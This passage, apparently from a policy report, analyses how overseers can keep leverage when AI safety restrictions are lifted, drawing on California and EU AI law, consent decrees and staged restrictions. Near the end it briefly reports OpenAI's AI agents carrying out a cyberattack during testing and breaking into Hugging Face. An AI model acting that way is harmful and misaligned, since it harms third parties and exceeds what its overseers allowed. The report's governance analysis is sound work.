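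The director appointments went smoothly, but they may not have been the more valuable terms. Tesla could choose the new directors as long as they were formally independent, and one of its choices, Ellison, had described himself as a close friend of Musk shortly before his appointment. Activist shareholders are more careful about who gets a seat. In about half of the settlements that Bebchuk and colleagues studied, someone affiliated with the activist joined the board. An overseer can name the appointees in the agreement, or at least keep a veto over the developer's choices.

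### What survives when a safety law falls

Legislators who have to weaken a safety law must also choose what to save. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024, and the state passed a milder one a year later. In 2026, a single European Union regulation postponed a large part of the AI Act and added new prohibitions.

| | Dropped, delayed or weakened | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | A duty to be able to shut models down; a state board for frontier models; the proposed liability for harm | Written safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company; published reasons for changing a safety plan |
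| EU, from the AI Act to the Digital Omnibus | Duties for high-risk systems, delayed by 12 or 16 months; the duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Registration, in a simpler form; strict limits on using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to send their safety plans to the state attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

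Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made large concessions before the final votes. In August 2024, on the industry's advice, he removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, as Bustamante recounts in a European legal newsletter. The bill then passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. The concessions may have won votes in the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill.

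In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and ignored how people used them. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and promised to work with the legislature on a better approach. The promise was not binding, but he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law.

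SB 53 mainly requires large developers to disclose information. They have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for reporting incidents. Under SB 53, developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

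These duties required little new work from the biggest companies, since the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, as the California Legislature acknowledged in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). But the state can now penalize a developer that ignores its own framework or makes materially misleading claims about following it. A developer can still change its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50. That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, because the framework rules apply only to companies with revenue of more than $500 million.

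Governor Newsom needed nobody's permission to veto SB 1047, and the legislature got only a statement of good intentions, so SB 53 was not something he gave in return for the veto. SB 53 itself looks more like a bargain, because its supporters needed his signature and left out the parts that would have burdened developers most. It still selects models by the amount of computing power used to train them, although Newsom had attacked SB 1047 for focusing on size. Developers also benefited because the law stops cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic AI risks.

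California also kept legal powers that did not depend on either bill. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents carried out during testing. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. An overseer should therefore check which powers it will have after a reversal before it uses leverage to get similar ones.

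The European case began on 19 November 2025, when the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presents the changes as a way to make Europe more competitive. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those built into products.

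The new ban covers systems designed to make the prohibited sexual images, as well as systems that can foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. It took effect on 2 December 2026. The delay and the ban arrived together, but that alone doesn't show that defenders of the AI Act accepted the delay in return for the ban.

The order of events suggests, however, that neither the Council nor the European Parliament had to make a concession to the other to get the ban. The Commission's proposal did not contain it. The Council, which represents national governments, added it on 13 March 2026, and two Parliament committees added their own version on 18 March (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Both institutions had therefore accepted the delay and adopted the ban before they began negotiating with each other. The ban followed a scandal over images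 made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement that PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reproduced. The ban may still have made the delay easier for some members to support.

Other parts of the Omnibus look more like the result of bargaining. The Commission wanted to give providers of existing AI systems six months to start marking AI-generated content, the Parliament's committees wanted three, and the final text allows four. The Council and the committees also restored a simplified duty to register certain systems.

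The MEPs' decision to fix the new dates for high-risk systems is harder to classify, because it gave companies certainty but removed the chance of an earlier start. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that, without fixed dates, the Commission could have brought the duties forward if standards were ready early.

Without an agreement, the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on 2 August 2026, so defenders of the duties had a strong fallback. They might have used it to ask for interim safeguards against the same harms, such as public reports on the systems used in hiring. The ban on sexual images is valuable, but it does not help people whom a faulty hiring system rejects in 2027.

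### Ranking the conditions

An overseer can compare very different conditions by estimating three numbers for each. The benefit is the amount by which the condition would reduce the remaining risk, beyond anything the developer would have done anyway. The chance is the probability that the developer will actually carry it out. The cost is what the developer would give up. The score is then:

score = benefit × chance ÷ cost

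The overseer starts with the highest-scoring condition and works down the list until the total burden on the developer reaches the most the developer would accept in exchange for the reversal. The score is divided by each condition's burden on the developer because the overseer's leverage is limited, and a demanding condition uses up leverage that could have secured several lighter ones.

Suppose a regulator has suspended a model and thinks the developer would accept conditions costing it up to 20 units to have the suspension lifted.

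| Condition | Benefit × chance | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish full test results before the model returns | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Appoint two named safety experts to the board | 15 × 0.8 = 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Get an outside reviewer's consent before the next release | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Post a bond against ignoring the reviewer | Raises the reviewer's chance to 0.9, adding 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
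| Stop training larger models for a year | 40 × 0.2 = 8 | 30 | 0.3 |

The regulator should ask for the first three, which cost 18 units and have an expected benefit of 33.5. The training freeze would have by far the largest benefit if the developer kept to it, but it costs more than the regulator can demand, and the developer would probably abandon it.

Because some conditions, such as the reviewer, can't be divided, the regulator should also compare a few complete packages. If the developer would give up only 17 units, the regulator would do better to leave out the board appointments and ask for the test results, the reviewer and the bond. These use exactly 17 units and have an expected benefit of 27.5, compared with 21.5 for the first two conditions, which would also fit within the limit.

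The chances are the hardest to estimate, and they depend heavily on how each condition is worded. If the developer could decide for itself what counted as a release, as Musk could at first with his tweets, the reviewer's chance might fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the score to 0.75. The regulator could prevent much of that loss by listing the kinds of release that need consent, which would put almost no burden on an honest developer.

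## Putting the terms into a court order

Once an overseer chooses its conditions, it needs somebody who can enforce them after it loses its leverage. If it has a legal claim against the developer, it can ask for a consent decree, which turns the agreed terms into a judge's order. American governments have used consent decrees for decades to restrain monopolies and reform jails and police departments. Some decrees lasted for years under officials who had no part in negotiating them, but other proposed decrees never took effect because a new administration dropped the case before a judge signed.

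### From complaint to contempt

The process begins when the overseer files a complaint accusing the developer of breaking a particular law. The two sides negotiate terms, often before the filing, and submit a proposed decree to the court. The judge checks that the terms are lawful, fair and connected to the dispute, but does not hold a trial. The proposal becomes a court order only when the judge enters it by signing it and placing it on the court's record.

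Federal antitrust cases take longer, because the Tunney Act of 1974 requires the government to publish a proposed settlement and respond to public comments. The government settled its case against Microsoft in November 2001. Filings listed by the U.S. Department of Justice show that the government answered the comments and revised the proposal in February 2002, then asked the judge in May to enter it. The judge did so on 12 November, according to the timeline in Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*. An overseer that lifted its restriction when it signed a settlement could therefore wait a year for an enforceable order.

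The judge keeps jurisdiction after entering a decree, so either side can later ask the judge to interpret or change a term. If the developer disobeys, the overseer can ask the judge to hold it in contempt, as the SEC did with Musk in 2019. The judge can then impose fines that continue until the developer complies. But the overseer has to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, and will usually fail if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order forbade the developer's conduct.

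Apple is testing the limits of this power. In 2021 a judge ordered it to let app developers direct customers to payment methods outside its App Store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on the resulting sales, and in 2025 the judge held it in contempt. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has scheduled argument in the case for 11 January 2027. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that a Utah-led coalition of states has urged the justices to uphold the contempt ruling, and so have companies including Spotify and Microsoft.

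### Why the overseer needs a legal claim

Courts have no general power to supervise companies considered dangerous. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a consent decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law on which the complaint is based. Within these limits, the parties can agree to more than a judge could have ordered after a trial. An attorney general who accuses a developer of misleading customers about its safety tests could therefore agree to a settlement that requires outside testing and published results. A cap on the size of the developer's next model would be much harder to connect to that complaint.

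The claim also gives the overseer leverage, because a developer agrees to a decree mainly to avoid the risk of something worse. The overseer does not have to be sure of winning, but if a judge would probably dismiss the complaint, the developer can wait for that instead of agreeing. A state can often find a claim in its general laws, as California did against OpenAI.

### How a party can loosen a decree

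Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to release a party from an order if continuing to apply it would no longer be fair. For decades, courts used a demanding test from a 1932 case against meatpackers, which required the party to show that new and unforeseen conditions had caused it a "grievous wrong".

The U.S. Supreme Court made the test easier to meet in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, had agreed to build a new jail with single cells for people awaiting trial. The number of inmates then rose faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some cells. The Court held that a party can seek a modification by showing a significant change in the facts or the law. For example, new facts might make compliance substantially more burdensome, or unforeseen obstacles might make the decree unworkable.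 A party cannot normally rely on events that it actually anticipated when it signed.

The modification also has to fit the problem. The Supreme Court explained that a judge should deal with the difficulties the change has created, not cut the whole decree back to the constitutional minimum. Suppose a developer had agreed that a particular laboratory would test all its models, and the laboratory closed. The judge could approve a different laboratory, but the closure would not justify ending the tests.

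*Horne v. Flores* gave governments another ground for seeking relief from a court order. A federal court had ordered Arizona to improve its teaching of pupils who were learning English, and state officials later asked for relief. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) told the lower courts to reconsider the request more flexibly. It said federal courts go too far if their decrees aim to eliminate a condition that does not violate federal law or flow from a violation. A judge therefore has to consider whether the original violation still exists, even if the state has not done everything the order required.

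Kim argues in *Changed Circumstances* that the ruling in *Horne* made possible a reading of the rule that would help governments end such orders. Lower courts struggled to apply the ruling, and Kelley's *Saving 60(b)(5)* describes their confusion over whether it covers injunctions, consent decrees, both or neither.

*Rufo* and *Horne* both involved public bodies, and much of the reasoning concerned the freedom of elected officials to govern. An AI company cannot make that argument. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) describes a split among lower courts over how far the easier test applied to other decrees, including antitrust ones. An overseer would be wise to assume that the test applies to an AI company's decree too. AI develops so quickly that a developer could soon point to a significant change in the facts. The decree can make this harder by listing the changes both sides expect,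 such as more capable models and stronger rivals, and stating that the terms will continue anyway.

### Microsoft after the break-up order

The government's case against Microsoft resembles the reversal of a safety action, because the government won the most severe remedy available, lost it and settled for less. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 1998, accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, mainly by obstructing Netscape's rival web browser. In June 2000 the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and the other for applications such as Office. He suspended the order while Microsoft appealed, so the split never began.

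A year later, the appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but reversed the break-up order, according to a California Lawyers Association article on the Google case. Jackson had not held a hearing on the remedy, and he had talked to reporters about the case while it was still before him. The appeals court sent the case to a different judge.

On 6 September 2001 the Justice Department, by then under President George W. Bush, announced that it would no longer seek to break up Microsoft. It settled with the company about two months later. The appeals court had already made that threat much weaker by saying that a break-up would require clearer evidence that Microsoft's misconduct had caused its dominance. The department therefore lost less than it might seem by publicly giving up its biggest threat before it had obtained anything in return. It still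 had a ruling that Microsoft had broken the law, so Microsoft could expect a judge to impose some restrictions if the talks failed.

The settlement kept Microsoft intact but restricted its conduct. The company could not retaliate against computer makers that shipped rival software, and it had to let them hide its browser. It also had to give other software companies the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. A technical committee of three experts, with access to Microsoft's source code, investigated complaints and checked compliance. Nine states held out for tougher terms, but the judge granted them little more.

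The judgment was supposed to last five years but lasted eight and a half, mainly because of a term requiring Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules that Windows computers use to exchange data with servers. Rivals could not use the protocols without accurate documentation. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to extend the licensing programme and the terms for enforcing it by two years, and agreed that the government could ask for up to three years more. The U.S. Department of Justice used this right to seek an extension to 12 May 2011.

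More than 400 Microsoft employees worked on the documentation, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft antitrust deal set to expire* (2011). In a court filing that April, the U.S. Department of Justice (2011) and the states concluded that the documentation was good enough and let the judgment expire.

People still disagree about whether the terms changed the market. In *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), the Justice Department credited the case with allowing the market to operate fairly and openly, and claimed to have helped create the conditions for cloud computing and mobile devices. In *The Book Is Closed On Microsoft/DOJ Antitrust Case*, the trade publication Silicon UK accused the department of "basically taking credit for the entire tech landscape".

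The economist Carl Shapiro argued in more detail in *Microsoft: A Remedial Failure* (2009) that the terms had not restored the competition Microsoft had suppressed. Netscape had lost the browser market before the judgment took effect, and Windows still ran the great majority of personal computers. Defenders of the decree reply that Google and other web companies grew while Microsoft was under orders not to use Windows against its rivals. Nobody can know how Microsoft would have treated them without those orders. The documentation is better evidence for the value of a decree, because the government could keep demanding it until it was adequate.

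### The Google search remedies

A judge set Google's terms because the company took its case to judgment instead of settling. The terms are still useful to an overseer because they show what a court is likely to order if settlement talks fail.

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. By 2021 Google was paying them $26.3 billion a year. The plaintiffs asked Mehta for an order of up to ten years that would ban the payments and make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google proposed a three-year order that would do little more than end its exclusive contracts.

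Mehta refused to order the sale. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that the plaintiffs had "overreached", because Google had not used Chrome to impose any illegal restraint. He called a sale "a poor fit for this case", as quoted by the law firm Hughes Hubbard. He also rejected the payment ban, which he thought could cripple some of the companies that receive the money. He said he might reconsider the ban if competition did not recover.

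The judge told the two sides to turn his ruling into a joint draft. "That is when the devil reared its head," he wrote in a later opinion on their disputes over the wording. He signed the District Court's *Final Judgment* (2025) on 5 December, three months after the ruling. The judgment bans exclusive contracts and limits default agreements to one year. Google has to share parts of its search index and some user data with qualified rivals for six years. It also has to offer those rivals five-year licences to its search results, which at first can cover no more than 40% of their queries.

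A. Douglas Melamed, a former Justice Department antitrust official, approved of the decision not to break up Google. In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025), he and his co-author praised Mehta for mostly fitting the remedy to the wrong. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said in *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* (2025) that the data sharing and the end of exclusive contracts did "nothing to right those wrongs".

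Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In May, Mehta refused to pause the data sharing but said Google could ask again once a competitor was ready to receive the data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026).

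The plaintiffs no longer seek the sale of Chrome. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in October, challenges only the refusal to ban payments and argues that Mehta never decided whether competition could recover without a ban. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told Mehta the government's plans for carrying out the judgment go beyond his order.

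An overseer should not expect a developer to concede much to avoid a break-up. In September 2026, after a judge in Virginia refused to split up Google's advertising technology business, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counted three attempts by federal agencies to break up large technology companies, all of which failed. Settling can save years, because a party that has consented to an order can rarely appeal against it. The Google case, for example, is six years old, and its remedies are still in dispute.

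### Minneapolis and Louisville

A signed agreement gives much less protection until a judge approves it. After police killed Breonna Taylor in Louisville and George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, the Justice Department investigated both cities' police forces and reported patterns of unconstitutional policing. Both cities agreed to consent decrees, but the department did not file them in court until December 2024 and January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

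On 21 May 2025, under President Trump, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it was dropping both cases. It said its predecessors had filed them "at the last minute", relied on flawed methods, and wrongly equated statistical disparities with intentional discrimination. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that the department also withdrew its findings against police in both cities and six other places. Fox News (2025) noted that a judge had not yet approved the Louisville decree. On 27 May, a federal judge dismissed the Minneapolis case at the department's request.

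The department could not end older decrees so easily. More than a dozen were still in force, and it would have had to persuade a judge to end each one, according to *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements*, an Associated Press report carried by WCCB Charlotte.

Minneapolis remained under a separate agreement with the Minnesota Department of Human Rights, which had conducted its own investigation after Floyd's murder. The agreement was based on state civil rights law, and a state judge had approved it in July 2023. The Justice Department was not a party, so it could not withdraw the agreement.

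The mayor also ordered city employees to carry out the reforms in the abandoned federal decree, except those that the state agreement already covered or that conflicted with it. The order will remain in force under future mayors unless one of them rescinds it, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Department of Justice consent decree*. Louisville Public Media's *Louisville consent decree* (2025) reports that Louisville's mayor, Craig Greenberg, also said the reforms would continue. These promises depend on current and future mayors, whereas a court can hold Minneapolis to its state agreement.

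The federal and state agreements had similar aims, but the state one had an independent plaintiff and a judge's signature. A federal regulator negotiating with an AI developer could invite a state attorney general to join the case under state law. The regulator should also keep its restriction in place until the judge enters the decree, particularly if an election is close.

### Evidence from police decrees

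Researchers have studied police decrees more than most other kinds, and the results are mixed. In *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (2017), Zachary Powell, Michele Bisaccia Meitl and John Worrall followed 23 police departments and compared federal civil rights lawsuits against them with and without a decree. Departments faced 23% to 36% fewer lawsuits under a decree, depending on the statistical model. This suggests the decrees helped, but the Justice Department picks departments in crisis, and some of them would probably have improved anyway. The number of lawsuits is also an imperfect measure of misconduct.

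In *Policing the Police* (2020), Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer compared crime in cities before and after the government investigated their police, using similar cities as a control. On average, homicides and total crime fell after most of the investigations. But in five cities where the investigation followed a widely publicised incident, crime rose sharply, with almost 900 more homicides than expected over two years. The most likely explanation was that officers suddenly did much less. In Chicago, their contacts with civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the announcement. Devi and Fryer found little evidence that the decrees' terms caused the increase in crime.

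Predicting an AI company's behaviour from either study would be a stretch, but they suggest that before the decree starts, an overseer should measure the harm it wants to reduce, and that it should watch for side effects. For example, a developer's staff might respond to an intrusive investigation by recording fewer safety concerns in writing.

### Objections to government by decree

Critics have long complained that consent decrees let judges run institutions they do not understand. *Aging Injunctions and the Legacy of Institutional Reform Litigation* (2017) cites decades of such work, including Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod's book *Democracy by Decree* (2003). Mehta shared some of this unease, writing that choosing remedies for Google required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was not "exactly a judge's forte".

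A judge has an easier task in a consent case, because the parties write the terms and can appoint experts to advise on them. The democratic part of the objection is also weaker against an AI company than against a city, since the public did not elect the company's executives. But the judge may still have to settle technical disputes about the decree years later.

Age is a more serious problem. City Journal complained in 2009 that "judicial decrees against state and local governments live forever". In AI, even a short decree could become outdated. No witness at Google's 2023 liability trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. The parties can reduce this risk by setting an expiry date and defining duties by what a model can do instead of naming today's products. Courts can deal with some of the remaining surprises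 under Rule 60(b)(5).

Consent decrees also let officials bind their successors. The legal scholar Michael McConnell raised this objection in his 1987 article *Why Hold Elections?* An official who cannot get a policy through the legislature might agree to it in a friendly lawsuit, and the next administration would have to obey it. The Justice Department made a similar complaint about last-minute filings in Louisville and Minneapolis.

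An overseer has good reason to want terms that outlast it, because otherwise the developer can wait for a more lenient successor. Governments also bind their successors whenever they borrow money or sign long contracts. These arguments for a binding decree are strongest when the decree enforces a law the legislature has already passed and the two sides were genuine opponents.

Binding successors can also make AI less safe. A sympathetic administration could give a developer a weak decree and a promise not to sue over the same conduct, and a stricter successor would be bound by both.

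### Clauses to draft

The Google judgment is a useful model for an AI decree because it is recent, detailed and partly about AI products. An overseer could adapt several of its clauses and add others to deal with the problems in the Minneapolis, Louisville and *Rufo* cases.

| Clause | What it should settle | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Which law the developer allegedly broke, on what facts, and how each term would remedy the breach | After *Horne*, a party may argue that an order no longer addresses any violation |
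| Parties bound | The company, its officers, subsidiaries and successors | The Google judgment covers all of these |
| Duties | Specific acts, with definitions and deadlines | The Google judgment defines 32 terms. Mehta rejected a general ban on circumvention as too vague |
| Start date | The developer complies from signing, and the overseer lifts its restriction only after the judge enters the decree | The Justice Department abandoned the Louisville and Minneapolis decrees before any judge had entered them |
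| Second enforcer | Another public body with its own legal claim and its own right to go to court | Minneapolis's state agreement survived the federal withdrawal |
| Technical experts | Who chooses them, what they can inspect and who pays | Google pays for a committee of five, and chooses one member |
| Expected changes | Developments that will not excuse the developer | Under *Rufo*, a party cannot normally rely on events it anticipated |
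| Modification | Who can ask for a change, and which terms stay in force while the judge decides | Without this, a developer may treat a pending request as a pause |
| Early ending | Whose agreement is necessary | The federal government, a committee of states and Google must all agree to end the Google judgment early by notice |
| Expiry and extension | A fixed end date, and the grounds for a longer term | Google's judgment lasts six years. For four years afterwards, a plaintiff with evidence of an earlier breach can ask for at least four more years of compliance |
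| Reserved powers | The overseer's right to act on new dangers and on conduct outside the complaint | A broad promise not to sue could tie the hands of a stricter successor |

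## Lifting a restriction in stages

An overseer can keep part of its restriction even when it has no lawsuit to settle and so cannot get a consent decree. It restores what people need most urgently, keeps a limit that burdens the developer every day, and removes that limit only when the developer passes stated tests. American regulators have used this method on an aircraft maker and a bank. In 2026, AI companies used something similar on themselves, although they also judged whether they had passed.

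### Why the developer has to act

Suppose a regulator has suspended a model that earned its developer $10 million a day. The regulator wants an outside security review, which would cost the developer $100 million including repairs. If the regulator lifts the whole suspension in return for a promise of a review, the developer saves money by stalling. The regulator then has to notice the delay, show that it is unreasonable and suspend the model again, by which time thousands of customers may depend on it.

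The regulator could instead let existing customers back and bar new ones. If this restores $8 million a day, the developer is still losing $2 million a day and can stop the loss only by passing the review. It gains by doing so if

c × T > K

Let c be the daily cost of the remaining limit, T the number of days by which passing would shorten it, and K the cost of passing. For passing to be worthwhile here, T has to be more than 50 days. If the developer expects the limit to last another year without a review, waiting would cost $730 million, so it should start the work needed to pass. But if an election in 30 days will probably bring in a regulator who would drop the limit, waiting costs only $60 million and the developer will wait.

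The regulator can enforce the limit by doing nothing. This is useful because agencies are often slow and boards often divided, and while the limit is in place, delay mainly hurts the developer. The developer also has to prove that it has passed, whereas an overseer alleging contempt of a consent decree has to prove a breach.

The best limits hurt the developer a lot, do little harm to the public, and are easy for outsiders to check. A ban on taking new customers meets all three conditions fairly well. A cap on the computing power a company uses internally is much harder to check. To avoid hold-up, the overseer also needs to write down the tests before the first stage and set itself a deadline for judging the results.

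### Restoration clauses

An overseer that has lifted part of a restriction needs a restoration clause to keep control over that part, because the remaining limits don't provide it. The clause brings a restriction back automatically if a stated condition is not met. For example, a suspension might resume on 1 March unless a named laboratory has certified the developer's new safeguards.

In the best-known example, from diplomacy, the United Nations Security Council agreed in 2015 to lift its sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme. Any state in the nuclear deal could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, but could not use its veto to block them as it normally can. Britain, France and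 Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so restoring the sanctions did not ensure that every state followed them.

An AI agreement would need to specify what triggers the clause reimposing the restriction, who decides whether that has happened, how long the developer has to fix the problem, and how much of the restriction returns. A clause that brought back only the bar on new customers would be more believable than one that withdrew a popular product because a report was late. A public agency would also need legal authority for the clause, since the law may entitle a company to notice and a hearing before the restriction returns.

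### The cap on Boeing's production

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The next day the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grounded 171 aircraft of the same type. On 24 January it approved a procedure for returning them to service, which required airlines to inspect the panels, bolts and fittings on each aircraft and correct any faults. Alaska flew the first of its inspected aircraft on 26 January.

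At the same time, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX family, which includes the 737-9, at 38 aircraft a month. Mike Whitaker, then the agency's head, said it would not agree to an increase "until we are satisfied" that Boeing had solved its quality problems.

The inspections covered aircraft already in use, while the production cap addressed problems at the factory. Investigators soon found that the aircraft had left Boeing without four bolts meant to hold the panel, so the next fault could easily have been in a different part. Airlines got their aircraft back in about three weeks, but Boeing waited almost 21 months for permission to increase production.

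The FAA made its vague original test more specific. It gave Boeing 90 days to write an improvement plan, and by the end of May 2024 the two had settled on six measures, including parts shortages and hours spent redoing faulty work. The FAA used its own inspectors to decide whether Boeing had improved enough. It raised the limit to 42 planes a month on 17 October 2025, under a different president and FAA administrator.

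For most of this period, Boeing produced fewer planes than the cap allowed, because it slowed its lines to fix problems and then its machinists went on strike for more than seven weeks. It got back to 38 a month only around May 2025, so the cap restricted its actual output for about five months. Before that, the cap mattered mainly because it prevented Boeing from planning a faster recovery.

Critics attacked the decision from both sides. After the FAA cleared the aircraft, Ed Pierson, a former Boeing manager who campaigns on aviation safety, said he would not fly on one. Airlines such as Southwest had to cut their growth plans because Boeing delivered aircraft late, though the production problems would have delayed some of them anyway. A staged plan depends heavily on whoever judges the tests, which in this case was the FAA. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general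 found that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective.

### The cap on Wells Fargo's assets

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, imposed a similar limit on Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Under an order of 2 February 2018, the bank could not grow beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. It could still lend and take deposits within that total.

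Wells Fargo had 60 days to submit plans for improving its board's oversight and its control of risks. The Federal Reserve had to approve the plans, the bank had to carry them out, and an independent reviewer had to check the work. The order originally called for that review by the end of September 2018. The bank at first expected the cap to be lifted in the first half of 2019, but the Federal Reserve did not lift it until 3 June 2025.

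The cap may have cost Wells Fargo too little at first. The bank estimated that it would reduce annual profit by $300 million to $400 million, at a time when it was earning more than $20 billion a year. The cost grew as competitors expanded. JPMorgan Chase went from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion while Wells Fargo stayed the same size. A limit on growth therefore puts more pressure on a company the longer it lasts, but an overseer that wants quick results may need a restriction that costs the company more at the start.

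The Federal Reserve decided when the bank had passed. In May 2018 its chair, Jerome Powell, told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Board of Governors would vote on whether to lift the cap instead of leaving the decision to staff. This made it harder to lift the cap quietly. But the public could not read the independent reviewer's report, so outsiders largely had to trust the Board's judgement.

Warren, a longstanding critic of the bank, urged the Federal Reserve to keep the cap in place. She had some reason for doubt, because in December 2022 another regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, some of it while the cap was in force. But the cap also threatened to hurt people outside the bank, so in April 2020 the Federal Reserve had to exempt emergency loans to small businesses from it, and made Wells Fargo give up the profits on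 those loans.

When the cap ended, the remaining terms of the order stayed in force, including a second independent review to check that the improvements had lasted.

### Indonesia's block on Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, because of the risk of AI-generated pornography. It lifted the block about three weeks later, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X Corp, which runs the social network where many people use Grok, had committed in writing to concrete steps to improve the service and prevent abuse. Alexander Sabar, a senior official at the communications ministry, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process".

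The ministry described Grok's return as conditional and said it could block the service again if it found further violations. This threat was weaker than a restoration clause because officials would have to find a violation and then decide to act. Still, X Corp had good reason to take it seriously, since the ministry had already blocked Grok once.

Indonesia does not seem to have kept any part of the restriction. All of Grok became available again, so X Corp was no longer losing users there while officials checked its work. The ministry could have allowed text conversations first and kept image generation blocked until it had tested the new safeguards.

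Sabar said that X had put in place several "layered" measures and that the ministry would verify them continuously. The Jakarta Post reported no timetable, pass mark or plan to publish the results, and little is publicly known about the checks that followed. Without published results, it is hard to tell whether Grok has stayed available because the safeguards work or because nobody has tested them thoroughly.

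Malaysia suspended Grok on 11 January, and its regulator appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings. The country restored access nearly two weeks later, after the regulator said it had confirmation that the platform had added safeguards. The regulator did not specify the safeguards, so outsiders could not check them.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first stopped some of its work after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company had also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability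 in its safety framework.

OpenAI restarted work in stages. It reviewed each kind of work separately and moved safety and alignment research into its more secure systems first. It kept a significant number of other tasks involving Astra on hold, along with its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

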